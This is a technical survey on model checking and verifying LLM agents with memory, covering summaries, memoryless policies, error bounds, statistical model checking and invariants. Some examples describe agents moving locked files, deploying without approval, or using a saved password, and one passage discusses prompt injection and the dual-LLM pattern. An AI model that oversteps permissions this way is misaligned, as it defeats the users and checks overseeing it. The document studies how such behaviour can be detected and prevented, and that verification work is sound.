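*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) shows that a bounded state need not be small. It describes a transformer that chooses actions using a short buffer of recent steps and a summary of fixed capacity. The summary provably stays within fixed bounds however long the agent runs, because each update overwrites it. On tasks eight times longer than those in training, the agent maintained its performance, while agents with growing memories got worse. Its state occupies only 249.9 KB, but those roughly two million bits allow about 10^600,000 different states.

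A memory would need a much stricter format for a model checker to list all its possible contents. For example, 20 yes-or-no fields have 1,048,576 possible contents, and the software could reject any output that doesn't answer yes or no in every field. The agent would then lose any fact that the designer hadn't provided a field for.

### What a summary drops and what it preserves

Many agents, including Codex, summarise only when the conversation gets too long. This has the same effect on the state as a fixed-length memory. If two runs have the same summary and the same files, they have the same future, whatever happened before. If a summary omits that the user refused permission to delete a folder, and no file records the refusal, the refusal cannot affect anything the agent does later.

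A false statement in a summary is just as durable, because the evidence against it is gone. Yu and colleagues describe a run in which both problems occurred. The model had to find the headquarters of the company that had employed Sachin Warrier, a singer and former software engineer. Its memory was already full of other companies' addresses when it read, at update 289, that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai. At the next update, it added this fact at the end of the memory, but the length limit cut off the text after the company's description, so the location was lost. At update 317, the model condensed the memory and wrote that Tata was based in Faridabad, a city that apparently came from a note about another company. At update 433, it read that Warrier had worked for Tata and concluded that the answer was Faridabad.

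A larger memory might have prevented this error but not the one in another run, where the question was about the younger brother of an episode's guest star. At update 143, the model read that Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of Bill Murray. It didn't save this fact, which had no apparent connection with the question. At update 215, it read that Doyle-Murray was the guest star, but the chunk about his brother was no longer available. The model had been given the question in advance, but the relevance of the first fact depended on the second.

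Such losses seem to be rare in these tests. Yu and colleagues placed one group of relevant facts at the start of the document and the other at the end, so the memory had to preserve the first group through every update. With 448,000 tokens, or about 90 updates, accuracy was no lower than with randomly placed facts. We can also roughly estimate how often the model loses a fact from the decline in accuracy between the shortest and longest documents. If forgetting caused the entire decline, and each question needed two facts at random positions, the model would lose a given fact about once in 5,500 updates.

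*Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (2026) attributes part of the problem to keeping the memory as a single block of text. The model has to rewrite the whole block at each update, so retaining old information conflicts with adding new information.

A tester can measure how much a summary loses by continuing many runs from the full context and many from its summary, then comparing how often each group breaks a given rule. If the rates are equal, replacing the context with the summary is harmless for that rule, at least in the situations tested, and the two can share a state.

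Another solution is to keep the complete history outside the context and let the agent search it. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) trains an agent to do this and compares it with four other methods, including one that summarises the context and one that replaces old tool output with placeholders. The searching agent had the highest average accuracy across five tasks. *Memex(RL)* (2026) trains an agent to look up indexed records instead of repeatedly rewriting its context. Training increased the agent's success rate more than 3.5 times and reduced its largest working context by about 43%.

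These methods recover details that a summary would lose, but they make the complete history part of the state again. Because that history grows with every step, a verifier loses the benefit of summarising.

### A policy without memory

An agent can be checked exactly if it has no memory and its environment is small. Such an agent follows a memoryless policy, a rule that chooses actions using only the current state. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, checked language models that act as memoryless policies.

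Their tool starts with a Markov decision process that describes the environment. The tool turns the initial state into a prompt, sends it to the language model and extracts an action from the output. The Markov decision process then gives the possible next states and their probabilities. The tool repeats this for every new state it reaches, querying the model once per state. This produces an ordinary finite Markov chain, which the tool passes to Storm.

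They tested five small language models on three tasks. In the first, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In the second, called Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into one of four holes. The agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The third is a simple stock market in which the agent must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure over runs of any length, with the number of states in brackets.

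| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Neural network trained by trial and error | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Mistral's perfect result on Frozen Lake shows why one property is not enough. Its chain has 4 states and 10 transitions, which fits a policy that always chooses "up". The agent starts in a corner of the top row, which has no holes, so it would only slip sideways along that row, avoiding the water but never reaching the goal. Some of the zeros in the stock market could have a similar cause, since an agent that never buys anything can't go bankrupt.

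These results are exact even when the prompt omits part of the state, though the omission can make the policy worse. In the taxi task, the prompt gives the taxi's position and fuel but not the passenger's location. The policy therefore acts the same way wherever the passenger is, but the chain's state still includes the passenger's location.

The guarantee applies to a narrow setting. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that each prompt always produced the same output, and the same language model with another seed might be a different policy. Each result also covers the program that extracts the action from the model's output. DeepSeek's result in the taxi task includes two invalid outputs that the tool had to handle. The method also requires an accurate model of the environment, which is much harder to write for a customer-service system than for a grid.

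Computation time is another limit. Llama's chain for the stock market has 691 states and took 678 seconds, almost all of it spent running the language model. At that rate, a chain of a million states would take more than 11 days. DeepSeek, which reasons in writing before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

Agents can perform well on such tasks without memory. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, note that memoryless policies can achieve the best possible probability of reaching a goal in a finite Markov decision process. This assumes the policy sees the full state. They used a model checker to grade language models' answers to questions, such as which action is best, about seven small environments. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-size model 70%, while a model with a billion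 parameters did worse than random guessing. The poor results on Frozen Lake are therefore probably due more to the limited abilities of small models than to their lack of memory.

### Removing earlier reasoning

Most agents don't see the full state of their environment and have to infer it from their history. Much of that history may be the model's own reasoning, so removing the reasoning could make the state the agent carries much smaller. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested how removing it affects an agent's actions.

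The agent works in a small file system with three log files and a report. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked file. The first message lists the locked files. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, the system announces that it has switched the lock on one file, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent can work this out from the first message, the later announcements and its own commands.

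The main measure is the share of move or delete attempts that target a locked file. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, with 500 runs per row at eight turns and 300 at sixteen.

| Reasoning before each command | Kept from earlier turns | 8 turns | 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and short notes | 2.3% | 4.8% |
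| Yes | Commands, notes and full reasoning | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Over eight turns with three lock changes, nearly all of the benefit came from reasoning just before the action, and keeping earlier reasoning made no clear difference. Over sixteen turns with seven lock changes, keeping earlier reasoning reduced violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. The size of that reduction is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 5.1 percentage points.

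Like a false statement in a summary, an outdated note can continue to influence an agent. Mouseli and Moayedi found this effect even when the evidence against the note was still in the prompt. They selected 75 situations in which an earlier note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, then added an announcement that its lock had changed. When the agent did no new reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 10 cases with the notes removed and in 31 with them kept. With both the notes and new reasoning, it still did so in 21 cases.

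In all conditions, the prompt contained every earlier command and system message. Mouseli and Moayedi removed the agent's conclusions but kept the evidence for them, so the experiment doesn't show that a short window is enough. They note that earlier reasoning may matter more when the software also removes or summarises old observations.

Removing the reasoning still makes the state much smaller. The agent has 24 valid commands, and each of the three lock changes affects one of four files. From a given start, at most 24^7 × 4^3 (about 3 × 10^11) histories of commands and messages are possible before the eighth command. By contrast, the reasoning from a single turn could take 10^20,000 forms, given a limit of 4,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000.

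The file system has only 512 states if we ignore deleted files. Each of the four files is in one of two folders and either locked or unlocked, and the agent is in one of the two folders. A simple program can recover this state by replaying the history. If the software showed the model only the current state and the turn number, the agent would be a memoryless policy with about 4,000 possible situations, which is few enough to check all of them.

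The check would still be necessary, because an agent can act unsafely even with a correct description of the state. In another experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi added an accurate table of every file's lock status and location just before the command. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file in 32% of its attempts with the table and 49% without it. With its own reasoning, the rate was 6%. It often moved files that the table listed as locked.

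## How model error grows with the length of a run

A merged or fitted chain is rarely exact, and errors too small to notice in one step can add up over a long run. How fast they add up depends on whether they have the same direction and whether the run ends.

### A bound for n steps

Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the model's distribution over the next state is within total variation distance e of the real one. We can then simulate the model and the real system side by side. By a standard construction called coupling, we can draw the two next states so that each has its correct distribution and the two are equal with probability at least 1 − e. As long as the two runs have agreed so far, they have the same history, so we can repeat the construction at the next step. They therefore agree for n steps with probability at least (1 − e)^n. An event can occur in one run and not in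 the other only if the runs differ, so its two probabilities differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)^n,

which is never more than n·e. For e = 0.001, this is 0.01 after 10 steps, 0.10 after 100 and 0.63 after 1,000.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for Markov chains with labelled states, including chains with infinitely many states. The bound covers every property of the first n steps. They also relate the distance to how well an observer can tell the model from the real system. If a coin toss decides which of the two produces the run the observer sees, and the distance is 0.63, the best possible strategy guesses correctly about 82% of the time.

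No smaller bound holds in general. In Bian and Abate's example, one chain stays in its initial state, while the other moves to a failure state with probability e at each step and never leaves it. After n steps, their failure probabilities differ by exactly 1 − (1 − e)^n. Every error in this example raises the probability of failure, so the errors don't cancel out.

When errors cancel, the bound is much larger than the actual error. For the agent that alternates between planning and acting, the merged chain's failure rate is wrong by 0.02 at every step. After 100 steps, the bound is 0.87, but the survival probabilities differ by only 0.003.

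Bian and Abate also apply the result to merged states. If all states in a block have the same label, and the distributions over the next block for any two of them are within e of each other, the merged chain satisfies the same bound. In one of their examples, a weather model's state consists of whether it rained and the humidity, which can be any number between 0 and 1. They reduce the infinitely many states to 2,000 by splitting the humidity range into 1,000 intervals. The merged chain gives a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three, and the exact value is 0.3658.

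The condition must hold for every pair of states in a block, not just for neighbours. Bian and Abate construct a row of states in which each differs from the next by at most e, but the state at one end is certain to reach a given target in one step and the state at the other end can't reach it at all. A program that clusters contexts by their similarity to neighbouring contexts could produce a block like this.

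### From prediction error to whole runs

The largest error in any context is hard to measure for a language model. Developers usually measure the average KL error instead, and this adds up over steps. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm of the ratio between the real and the predicted probability is a sum with one term per step. Averaging over real runs gives a total error of n·d if the average error per step is d. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance between whole runs to

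√(n·d/2).

With d = 0.01 nats, the bound is 0.07 for one step and 0.71 for 100 steps. At 200 steps it reaches 1, the largest possible distance, so it gives no information from then on. If each step is a token, 200 steps is less than a page of text.

| Steps | Every step within 0.001 | Average KL error 0.01 nats | Average KL error 0.0001 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
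| 200 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | nearly 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which is tighter for large errors, lowers the bound at 200 steps from 1 to 0.93, but that is hardly more useful.

Errors can come close to these limits. Suppose a system never fails, but its model has a failure probability of 0.00995 per step and is otherwise perfect, so the KL error is 0.01 nats per step. Over 100 steps, the model gives a failure probability of 0.63 when the true probability is 0, and the bound on the difference is 0.71.

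The total error over a run matters, even when the error per token is tiny. In the example of the folder deleted without permission, the error averaged 0.00007 nats per token but totaled 0.693 nats over 10,000 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the real runs and the model's is therefore at most 0.59. The actual distance is 0.5.

To guarantee that every probability over a 10,000-step run is within 0.05 of its true value, the average error per step must be at most 5 × 10^−7 nats. For a process with 5 nats of predictive information, the short-window theorem guarantees an error that small only if the window is at least 10 million symbols, which is long enough to hold the entire run.

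### Properties without a time limit

Suppose an agent fails with probability one in a million at each step, and its model omits this transition. Only 0.1% of runs fail within 1,000 steps, so the model is nearly right about failure over that length. But half of all runs fail within about 693,000 steps, and the probability that a run eventually fails is 1, while the model puts it at 0.

The KL error is infinite when a model gives probability zero to something that can happen, so its exact value would reveal this mistake. But developers estimate the error from recorded steps, and 10,000 recorded steps have a 99% chance of containing no failure.

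The same two-state example appears in Solan's *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* (2000) and Chatterjee's *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011). Both papers study games in which two players influence a random process, and a Markov chain is the special case where neither player has a choice. They prove that the jump can't occur if the two chains have the same set of possible transitions, because long-run values then change continuously with the transition probabilities. Solan proves this for average rewards, and Chatterjee for a class of objectives that includes all the usual unbounded properties.

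Chatterjee also limits the size of the change. If S is the number of states, d the largest difference between corresponding transition probabilities and η the smallest positive probability in either chain, the long-run probabilities differ by at most

(1 + d/η)^(2S) − 1.

For a chain of 100 states with η = 0.01, guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.05 requires d to be at most 2.4 × 10^−6. Chatterjee gives an example in which, for small d, the difference grows in proportion to the number of states.

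A model with the same possible transitions as the agent can still be wrong about how long runs end if some of those transitions are very rare. Suppose that at each step an agent succeeds with probability one in a million, fails with the same probability and otherwise continues. Half of its runs eventually fail. If the model's probabilities are 0.5 in a million for success and 1.5 in a million for failure, three quarters of its runs eventually fail, although none of its probabilities is wrong by more than 0.5 in a million.

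The coupling argument gives a simpler bound when runs end. The two runs can separate only while they are still in progress, and at each such step they do so with probability at most e. The probability that they ever separate is therefore at most

e × (average number of steps in the model's runs).

In the last example, the average is 500,000 steps and e is 5 × 10^−7, so the bound is 0.25, which equals the actual difference. For the chain of working, done and failed, changing the failure probability from 0.020 to 0.021 shortens the average run to 9.9 steps. The probability of ever failing can then change by at most 0.0099, and it changes by 0.0079. A model checker can compute the average length from the model alone. If the model omits the only way a run can end, as in the one-in-a-million example, the average is infinite, so the bound is too, and it doesn't wrongly imply that the error is small.

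Under plain sampling, two language models with the same vocabulary and window have the same possible transitions. This satisfies the continuity condition, but Chatterjee's bound is useless here because there are so many states and the probabilities are so small. Top-p sampling can violate the condition. With a cutoff of 0.9, the sampler keeps only the most probable token if its probability is 0.9000001. If that probability falls to 0.8999999, the sampler also keeps the second most probable token, which may have a probability of nearly 0.1. A tiny change in the scores, such as from rounding the weights, can therefore make an impossible transition possible.

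### What recorded runs can guarantee

An engineer who can run a system but doesn't know its transition probabilities can use statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of a property by checking it in sampled runs. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) note in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* that this requires no knowledge of the chain when the property is bounded. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 independent runs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 26,500 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. These numbers don't depend on how many states the system has, just as the sample size for an opinion poll doesn't depend on the size of the population.

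Unbounded properties need additional information, because a run that hasn't failed yet might fail later. Daca and colleagues require only a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities. They observe each run until it seems to have entered a closed set, a set of states that it can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. Suppose the lower bound is 0.01 and the run keeps moving among the same few states. If the run could leave them, at least one of these states would have an exit with probability 0.01 or more. After 500 visits to each state, the chance of having missed that exit is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If no state in the set is a failure, the engineer can stop the run and count it as safe.

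A run may linger in several sets before reaching a closed one, and each could cause a false alarm. To keep the total error at 1%, the method therefore requires 527 visits to each state in the first set and raises that number by 69 for each further set.

Earlier methods that used the same lower bound also needed the number of states, and the run length they required grew exponentially with that number. Daca and colleagues' method does not need the number of states. It took 31 seconds on a benchmark with about 1.7 × 10^15 states, where a conventional model checker ran out of time. But it ran out of time on a 39-state chain whose runs pass through many misleading sets of states. The conventional checker solved that chain in 2 seconds.

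*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses the same assumption for systems that also choose actions. With a lower bound of 0.01 and an error of 1%, the method must sample each action at least 459 times in each state.

These methods estimate one probability, but an engineer may want a chain that is accurate for many properties. For the probability of eventual failure, a chain fitted by counting transitions is as accurate as direct estimation if every recorded run continues until it succeeds or fails. The chain's failure probability then exactly equals the share of recorded runs that failed. Every recorded arrival at an intermediate state is followed by a departure, so the average numbers of visits in the records satisfy the same equations as the expected numbers of visits in the fitted chain, and these equations have only one solution. About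 740 complete runs are therefore again enough for an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence.

The argument holds whether or not the system is Markov. It explains why a one-state chain fitted to complete runs of the agent with a hidden flag predicted the right share of successes but got their timing wrong. The argument fails if the engineer cuts the runs off after a fixed number of steps.

Estimating all properties accurately at once requires far more data. Suppose an agent's runs last 50 steps on average, and at each step the agent continues, succeeds or fails. To get the probability of every property within 0.05, the bound for runs that end requires e to be at most 0.05/50 = 0.001. Estimating the three step probabilities this precisely, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 2.4 million recorded steps, or 48,000 runs. The data needed grows with the square of the average run length, so runs ten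 times longer would require 100 times as many steps.

If runs never end, no amount of data is enough to make a fitted chain accurate for every property. Suppose a system goes left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the fitted chain goes left with probability 0.501. The probability that more than 50.05% of the first 10 million steps go left is about 0.001 in the real system and 0.999 in the fitted chain. A smaller error in the estimate would produce the same gap over a larger number of steps.

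A guarantee is possible for a narrower family, all properties of the form "the run reaches one of these states without first leaving that set". The engineer has to know which transitions are possible but doesn't need a lower bound on their probabilities. Adding a small number to the count of each possible transition, as *ProbGuard* does, then ensures that the fitted chain includes exactly those transitions. The number of visits required still depends on how long runs take to settle whether the property holds, which the engineer can estimate from the fitted chain as data accumulate.

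### What stored notes do to the assumptions

An agent's notes don't invalidate a direct test of a bounded property, however the agent uses them during a run, as long as the tester restores the notes to their starting state before each run. But to learn about 10,000-step runs this way, the tester has to run the agent for 10,000 steps.

The step-wise bound applies only if the error is at most e for all contents of the store that a run can produce. The average error in tests with a nearly empty store may be much lower than the error after months of use. In the hidden-flag example, the fitted chain's per-step failure rate is off by 0.07 in runs with the flag, so the bound for those runs exceeds 0.5 after ten steps.

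A lower bound on transition probabilities is easy to get for individual tokens. Top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.9 adds a token only while the more probable ones account for less than 0.9. More than 0.1 of the probability then remains, and the next token has the largest share of it. With a vocabulary of 200,000, every token it keeps therefore has a probability above 0.1/200,000 = 5 × 10^−7. With this bound, the method of Daca and colleagues would need about 9 million visits to each state to be 99% sure of having missed no exit. But an exact state includes the whole context and store, so an agent that only adds notes never returns to an earlier state.

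Merged states are visited often, but never seeing a transition from one is no longer strong evidence that the transition is impossible. Suppose an agent has asked for permission before each of 500 deployments, and the model records its state only as "deploying". If the chance of skipping the request were always either zero or at least 0.01, these visits would be strong evidence that it is zero. But the visits are not repeated trials of the same state if the agent asks only because of a retrieved note. The chance of skipping can then rise from zero to nearly 1 as soon as a newer note displaces that one.

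It is also harder to know which transitions are possible when the agent can save information. An agent without a database password can't change the database, so an engineer might exclude transitions in which it does. If the agent later finds the password in a document and saves it, those transitions become possible. The engineer could add a field to the state that records whether the agent has saved a password, but would have to anticipate every kind of note that gives the agent a new ability.

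When nobody can reset the store, all the data come from one long run. *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) determines how long a run is needed to learn a finite chain. The length depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades and on how rarely the chain visits its least common state. The result applies to ergodic chains, which keep returning to every state. An agent that never deletes its notes doesn't return to the states it was in before it wrote them, so one long run can't provide repeated observations of its early behaviour.

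## When a finite check holds for unbounded memory

Testing can't cover every note an agent might write, but a finite calculation sometimes can. Researchers in infinite-state verification have found conditions under which such calculations work for programs with unlimited counters, queues and databases. The conditions below are sufficient but not necessary. This limitation is unavoidable, because *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that every certification method fails to certify some safe agent.

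### Covering every possible step

A finite model over-approximates a system if we can assign each system state to a model state with the same labels, so that every move the system can make has a matching move between the corresponding model states. The model may also have moves that the system lacks. Every run of the system then has a matching run in the model, so if no run of the model reaches a failure, no run of the system does either, whatever the memory holds.

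Suppose an agent must not deploy software without the user's approval, and each approval covers one deployment. The model needs only the states "not approved", "approved" and "violation". It omits the agent's notes and lets the agent attempt any action at any time.

| Step | Rule only in the agent's instructions | Software refuses unapproved deployments |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves | to "approved" | to "approved" |
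| The agent deploys when "approved" | to "not approved" | to "not approved" |
| The agent tries to deploy when "not approved" | to "violation" | no change |
| Anything else | no change | no change |

In the last column, no step leads to "violation", so the rule holds for a store of any size. In the middle column, the checker reports a possible violation, which may be a false alarm because the agent may in fact always ask.

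To remove the alarm, an engineer would have to prove that the language model never requests an unapproved deployment. That claim is false under plain sampling, because every output has positive probability. It could be true under greedy decoding or top-p sampling, but the proof would have to cover every text that can fill the window, including anything the agent retrieves from its store. Gross and colleagues could query the model once per state because their policies had no memory. An over-approximation of an agent with notes normally has to allow every output except those the software rejects, such as commands outside a fixed list.

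Engineers have begun to verify agents in this way. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify, a tool that treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a finite machine defined by the software around the agent. The tool checks temporal-logic properties of that machine, including the integrity of the agent's memory. Evidence for how well this works is still limited. Dantas and colleagues rate the AgentVerify study as having a high risk of bias. They also find that most methods for checking agents before execution need a finite workflow graph specified in advance.

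The approach extends to probabilities if the finite model leaves the agent's choices open and treats only the results of tool calls as random. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds such a model from a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer, and uses ordinary logs to learn how tool calls change them. A filter then limits the probability of an unsafe outcome within a task of bounded length, for any agent that obeys the filter. The paper tests a filter built from a scripted agent's logs on that agent and on three open-weight language models. As with the bounds of Koohestani and colleagues, the agent's notes can invalidate this limit only by changing what a tool does, for instance when a permitted call runs a script that the agent saved earlier.

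Over-approximation rarely proves that an agent will reach a goal. A model that allows every output also allows the agent to write notes forever, so the property "the agent eventually finishes" fails in the finite model even if the real agent always finishes.

### Values that the program never inspects

Pierre Wolper showed in 1986 that a few data values can stand for infinitely many if a program only passes them along. Take a queue that should deliver messages in order. If its behavior doesn't depend on what the messages contain, the three values red, blue and white are enough to check this. Suppose the queue swapped two messages in some run. We could replace the first with "red", the second with "blue" and all the others with "white". The queue would behave exactly as before, so it would deliver blue before red. A checker that tries every input with one red message, a later blue one and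 any number of white ones will therefore find the error.

*On model checking data-independent systems with arrays without reset* uses a slightly broader definition. A program is data-independent with respect to a type if it only inputs, stores and outputs values of that type and tests whether two of them are equal. The paper proves that model checking is decidable for such programs even when they use arrays with infinitely many possible addresses and values, provided addresses and values are separate types. This doesn't contradict the undecidability result for agents with a store, because Schuurmans's agent has to compute the number of the neighbouring memory cell, which takes more than an equality test.

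A language model does much more with its notes than test whether they are equal, so replacing "ask before deploying" with "deploy without asking" can change everything the agent does next. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally models an agent using a function that takes each piece of untrusted text and determines whether the language model would treat it as an instruction and, if so, which tool call it requests. If the function gives different results for two notes, one can't be substituted for the other.

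Data independence can still hold for the program around the model. In the dual-LLM pattern, which *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) formalises, a fixed program controls the agent. The program can pass stored text to a quarantined language model and save the answer, but the text can't trigger tool calls of its own. The analysis assumes that an attacker chooses the model's answer.

Suppose such a program has the quarantined model summarize an email, then sends the summary to the user's own address. Since the program never inspects the summary, a single placeholder can stand for every possible summary in a proof that it always goes to the right person. The proof fails if the program instead sends the summary to whatever address the quarantined model returns. If the program branches on a yes-or-no answer from the model, the checker can follow both branches. None of these checks shows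 that the summary is accurate.

Nobody appears to have applied a data-independence theorem to an agent's notes. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows its program, both under the same monitor. It finds that in most cases an insecure agent can make some permitted tool call that the reference agent can't.

### A limited number of items

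Data independence limits how many different values a checker has to consider, but not how many the program can store at once. Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2012) studied business processes that update a database and call external services, which may return any value, in *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*. They call a system state-bounded if there is a number b such that the database always contains fewer than b different values. Infinitely many values can still enter and leave the database over a run.

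For a large class of properties, every state-bounded system has a finite model that satisfies the same properties. The proof uses the fact that the software can compare values only for equality. Suppose a database stores the number of the current request and the number of the last approved one. The software can check whether the two numbers are equal, but it can't distinguish the case where both are 4711 from the case where both are 9302. The database therefore has only two patterns, equal and different, although it has infinitely many possible contents. When a service returns a new value, the finite model can reuse one that has already left the database, so it needs only finitely many values.

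The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of slots.

| Slots | Equality patterns |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 52 |
| 10 | 115,975 |
| 20 | about 5 × 10^13 |

Because the finite model reuses values, it doesn't distinguish a new value from one that has returned after an absence. It therefore preserves properties that follow a value only while that value stays in the database. For example, a check on the model can verify that the agent never writes to an address while the address is on a block list, but not that the agent never again writes to an address that was once on the list. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues prove that checking properties of the second kind is undecidable in general, even for state-bounded systems. Keeping every blocked address in the database would solve this problem, but the database might then grow without limit, and without a bound even simple "never" properties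 are undecidable.

A language model counts as an external service because the definition allows the same request to produce different answers. A note of any length counts as a single value, so the bound limits the number of notes, not their size. An agent with at most ten notes could satisfy the condition even if each note is a million words long. But the finite model treats notes as opaque and assumes that the language model can return anything, so its verdicts depend only on the rules the software enforces.

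Determining whether a system is state-bounded is also undecidable, but an engineer can guarantee a bound by preventing the software from storing more than b items. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues also give a test that examines only the program's rules, looking for a cycle that keeps generating new values and feeds another cycle that keeps copying old ones forward. An agent that saves a new note after every task and never deletes any has this structure. The theorem would suit an agent with a small table of requests and approvals much better, but nobody seems to have applied it to language-model agents.

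### A store that returns to a small size

The lack of a memory limit may matter little if the memory rarely gets large. Suppose an agent keeps a to-do list in its notes. At each step, it adds a note with probability p, or completes a task and deletes its note with probability 1 − p. It starts with one note and stops when the list is empty. We want the probability that it ever stops.

We can make this chain finite by cutting it off at N notes and treating every run that gets there as undecided. With r = (1 − p)/p, the undecided share is

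(r − 1)/(r^N − 1),

or 1/N if p = 0.5.

| Cut-off N | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0088 | 0.100 | 0.339 |
| 20 | 0.00015 | 0.050 | 0.333 |
| 40 | 0.00000005 | 0.025 | 0.333 |

For p = 0.4, a cut-off at 20 notes is enough to prove that the agent finishes with probability at least 0.99985. For p = 0.6, the undecided share never falls below one third, because the list grows forever in a third of all runs. However large we make the cut-off N, the calculation can only place the probability of finishing, which is 2/3, between about 2/3 and 1.

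*Decisive Markov Chains* (Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr, 2007) identifies the property that separates these cases. A chain is decisive for a target if, with probability 1, a run either reaches the target or reaches a state from which the target is unreachable. The to-do list is decisive for "finished" if p is at most 0.5. For a decisive chain, the paper proves that a simple search can calculate the probability of reaching the target to any precision. The search follows all paths from the start and adds up the probabilities of those that have reached the target and those that no longer can, stopping when the total is close enough to 1.

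In *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains*, Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad (2024) prove that this search works only for decisive chains. Estimating the probability from simulated runs also works only for decisive chains, because a run has to end before it can be counted. They also note that decisiveness doesn't guarantee a reasonable running time. For p = 0.5, each simulated run of the to-do list ends with probability 1, but its expected length is infinite.

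If a chain isn't decisive, we can sometimes simulate a decisive one instead and correct the result. Barbot and colleagues develop this idea for several kinds of infinite chain. In the example with p = 0.6, we can simulate the list with p = 0.4, so that every run finishes, and weight each run by its real probability divided by its simulated probability. A run that adds k notes deletes k + 1, so this ratio is always 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and even a single run gives the right answer. The correction requires knowing how the size of the store affects each step, which is easy for a counter but not for an agent.

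An agent that learns from its notes may not be decisive. Suppose it saves a lesson after every task, and its probability of failing at task k is 1/(k + 1)², which is 1/4 at the first task and 1/9 at the second. The agent has a 50% chance of never failing, although failure always remains possible. A search through the first 100 tasks finds a failure probability of 0.495 and leaves the other 0.505 undecided. Searching more tasks hardly changes this.

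Abdulla and colleagues prove that a chain is decisive for every target if it has a finite attractor, a finite set of states that the chain reaches with probability 1 from anywhere. Their main example is a system that sends messages through unlimited queues, where each waiting message has a fixed chance of getting lost at every step. An agent that forgets can behave similarly. Suppose its notes have a maximum length, it adds at most one per step, and the software deletes each note with probability 0.01 per step. With more than 100 notes, the store loses more than it gains on average, so it keeps returning to a moderate size, whatever the language model writes. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) proves that a finite attractor is also enough when the Markov model leaves such choices open.

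Few people would want such an agent, because it would forget after 100 steps on average that the user had refused permission. The attractor would also be far too large to search, since a hundred notes of 100 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 200,000, have about 10^53,000 possible contents.

A more practical reason for decisiveness is that runs end for good. The earlier argument about stop tokens also applies to an agent's calls, so under plain sampling every run ends with probability 1, however large the store is. Nothing can happen after a run ends, so the chain is decisive for every target. If the agent ends its run with probability at least 0.01 at each call, a run takes at most 100 calls on average, and a tester can estimate the probability of failure by simulating complete runs. A limit on the number of calls has the same effect. The argument fails for a series of sessions that share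 persistent memory, because the series has no end.

No one seems to have tested whether a real agent's store has a finite attractor, or to have applied these algorithms to one.

### Certificates

A certificate proves a property of infinitely many states without listing them. The usual certificate that something never happens is an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can make false. If the condition also rules out failure, the system never fails.

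Suppose an agent may send email only to addresses on a list that the user has approved. The condition "every address in the log of sent mail is on the list" is true at the start, when the log and the list are empty. It stays true when the user adds an address or the agent writes a note. It also stays true when the agent sends an email, provided the software checks the list first. The condition therefore holds for logs and notes of any length.

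A useful invariant can be hard to find. If the user takes an address off the list after the agent has written to it, the condition becomes false even though the agent broke no rule. The engineer could instead use "every entry in the log has an approval that was valid at the time". *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) uses invariants for neural agents that carry a hidden state from step to step, and reports that finding them in practice isn't straightforward. Its algorithm searches for the largest and smallest possible invariants, starting the search for the largest with the set of all states.

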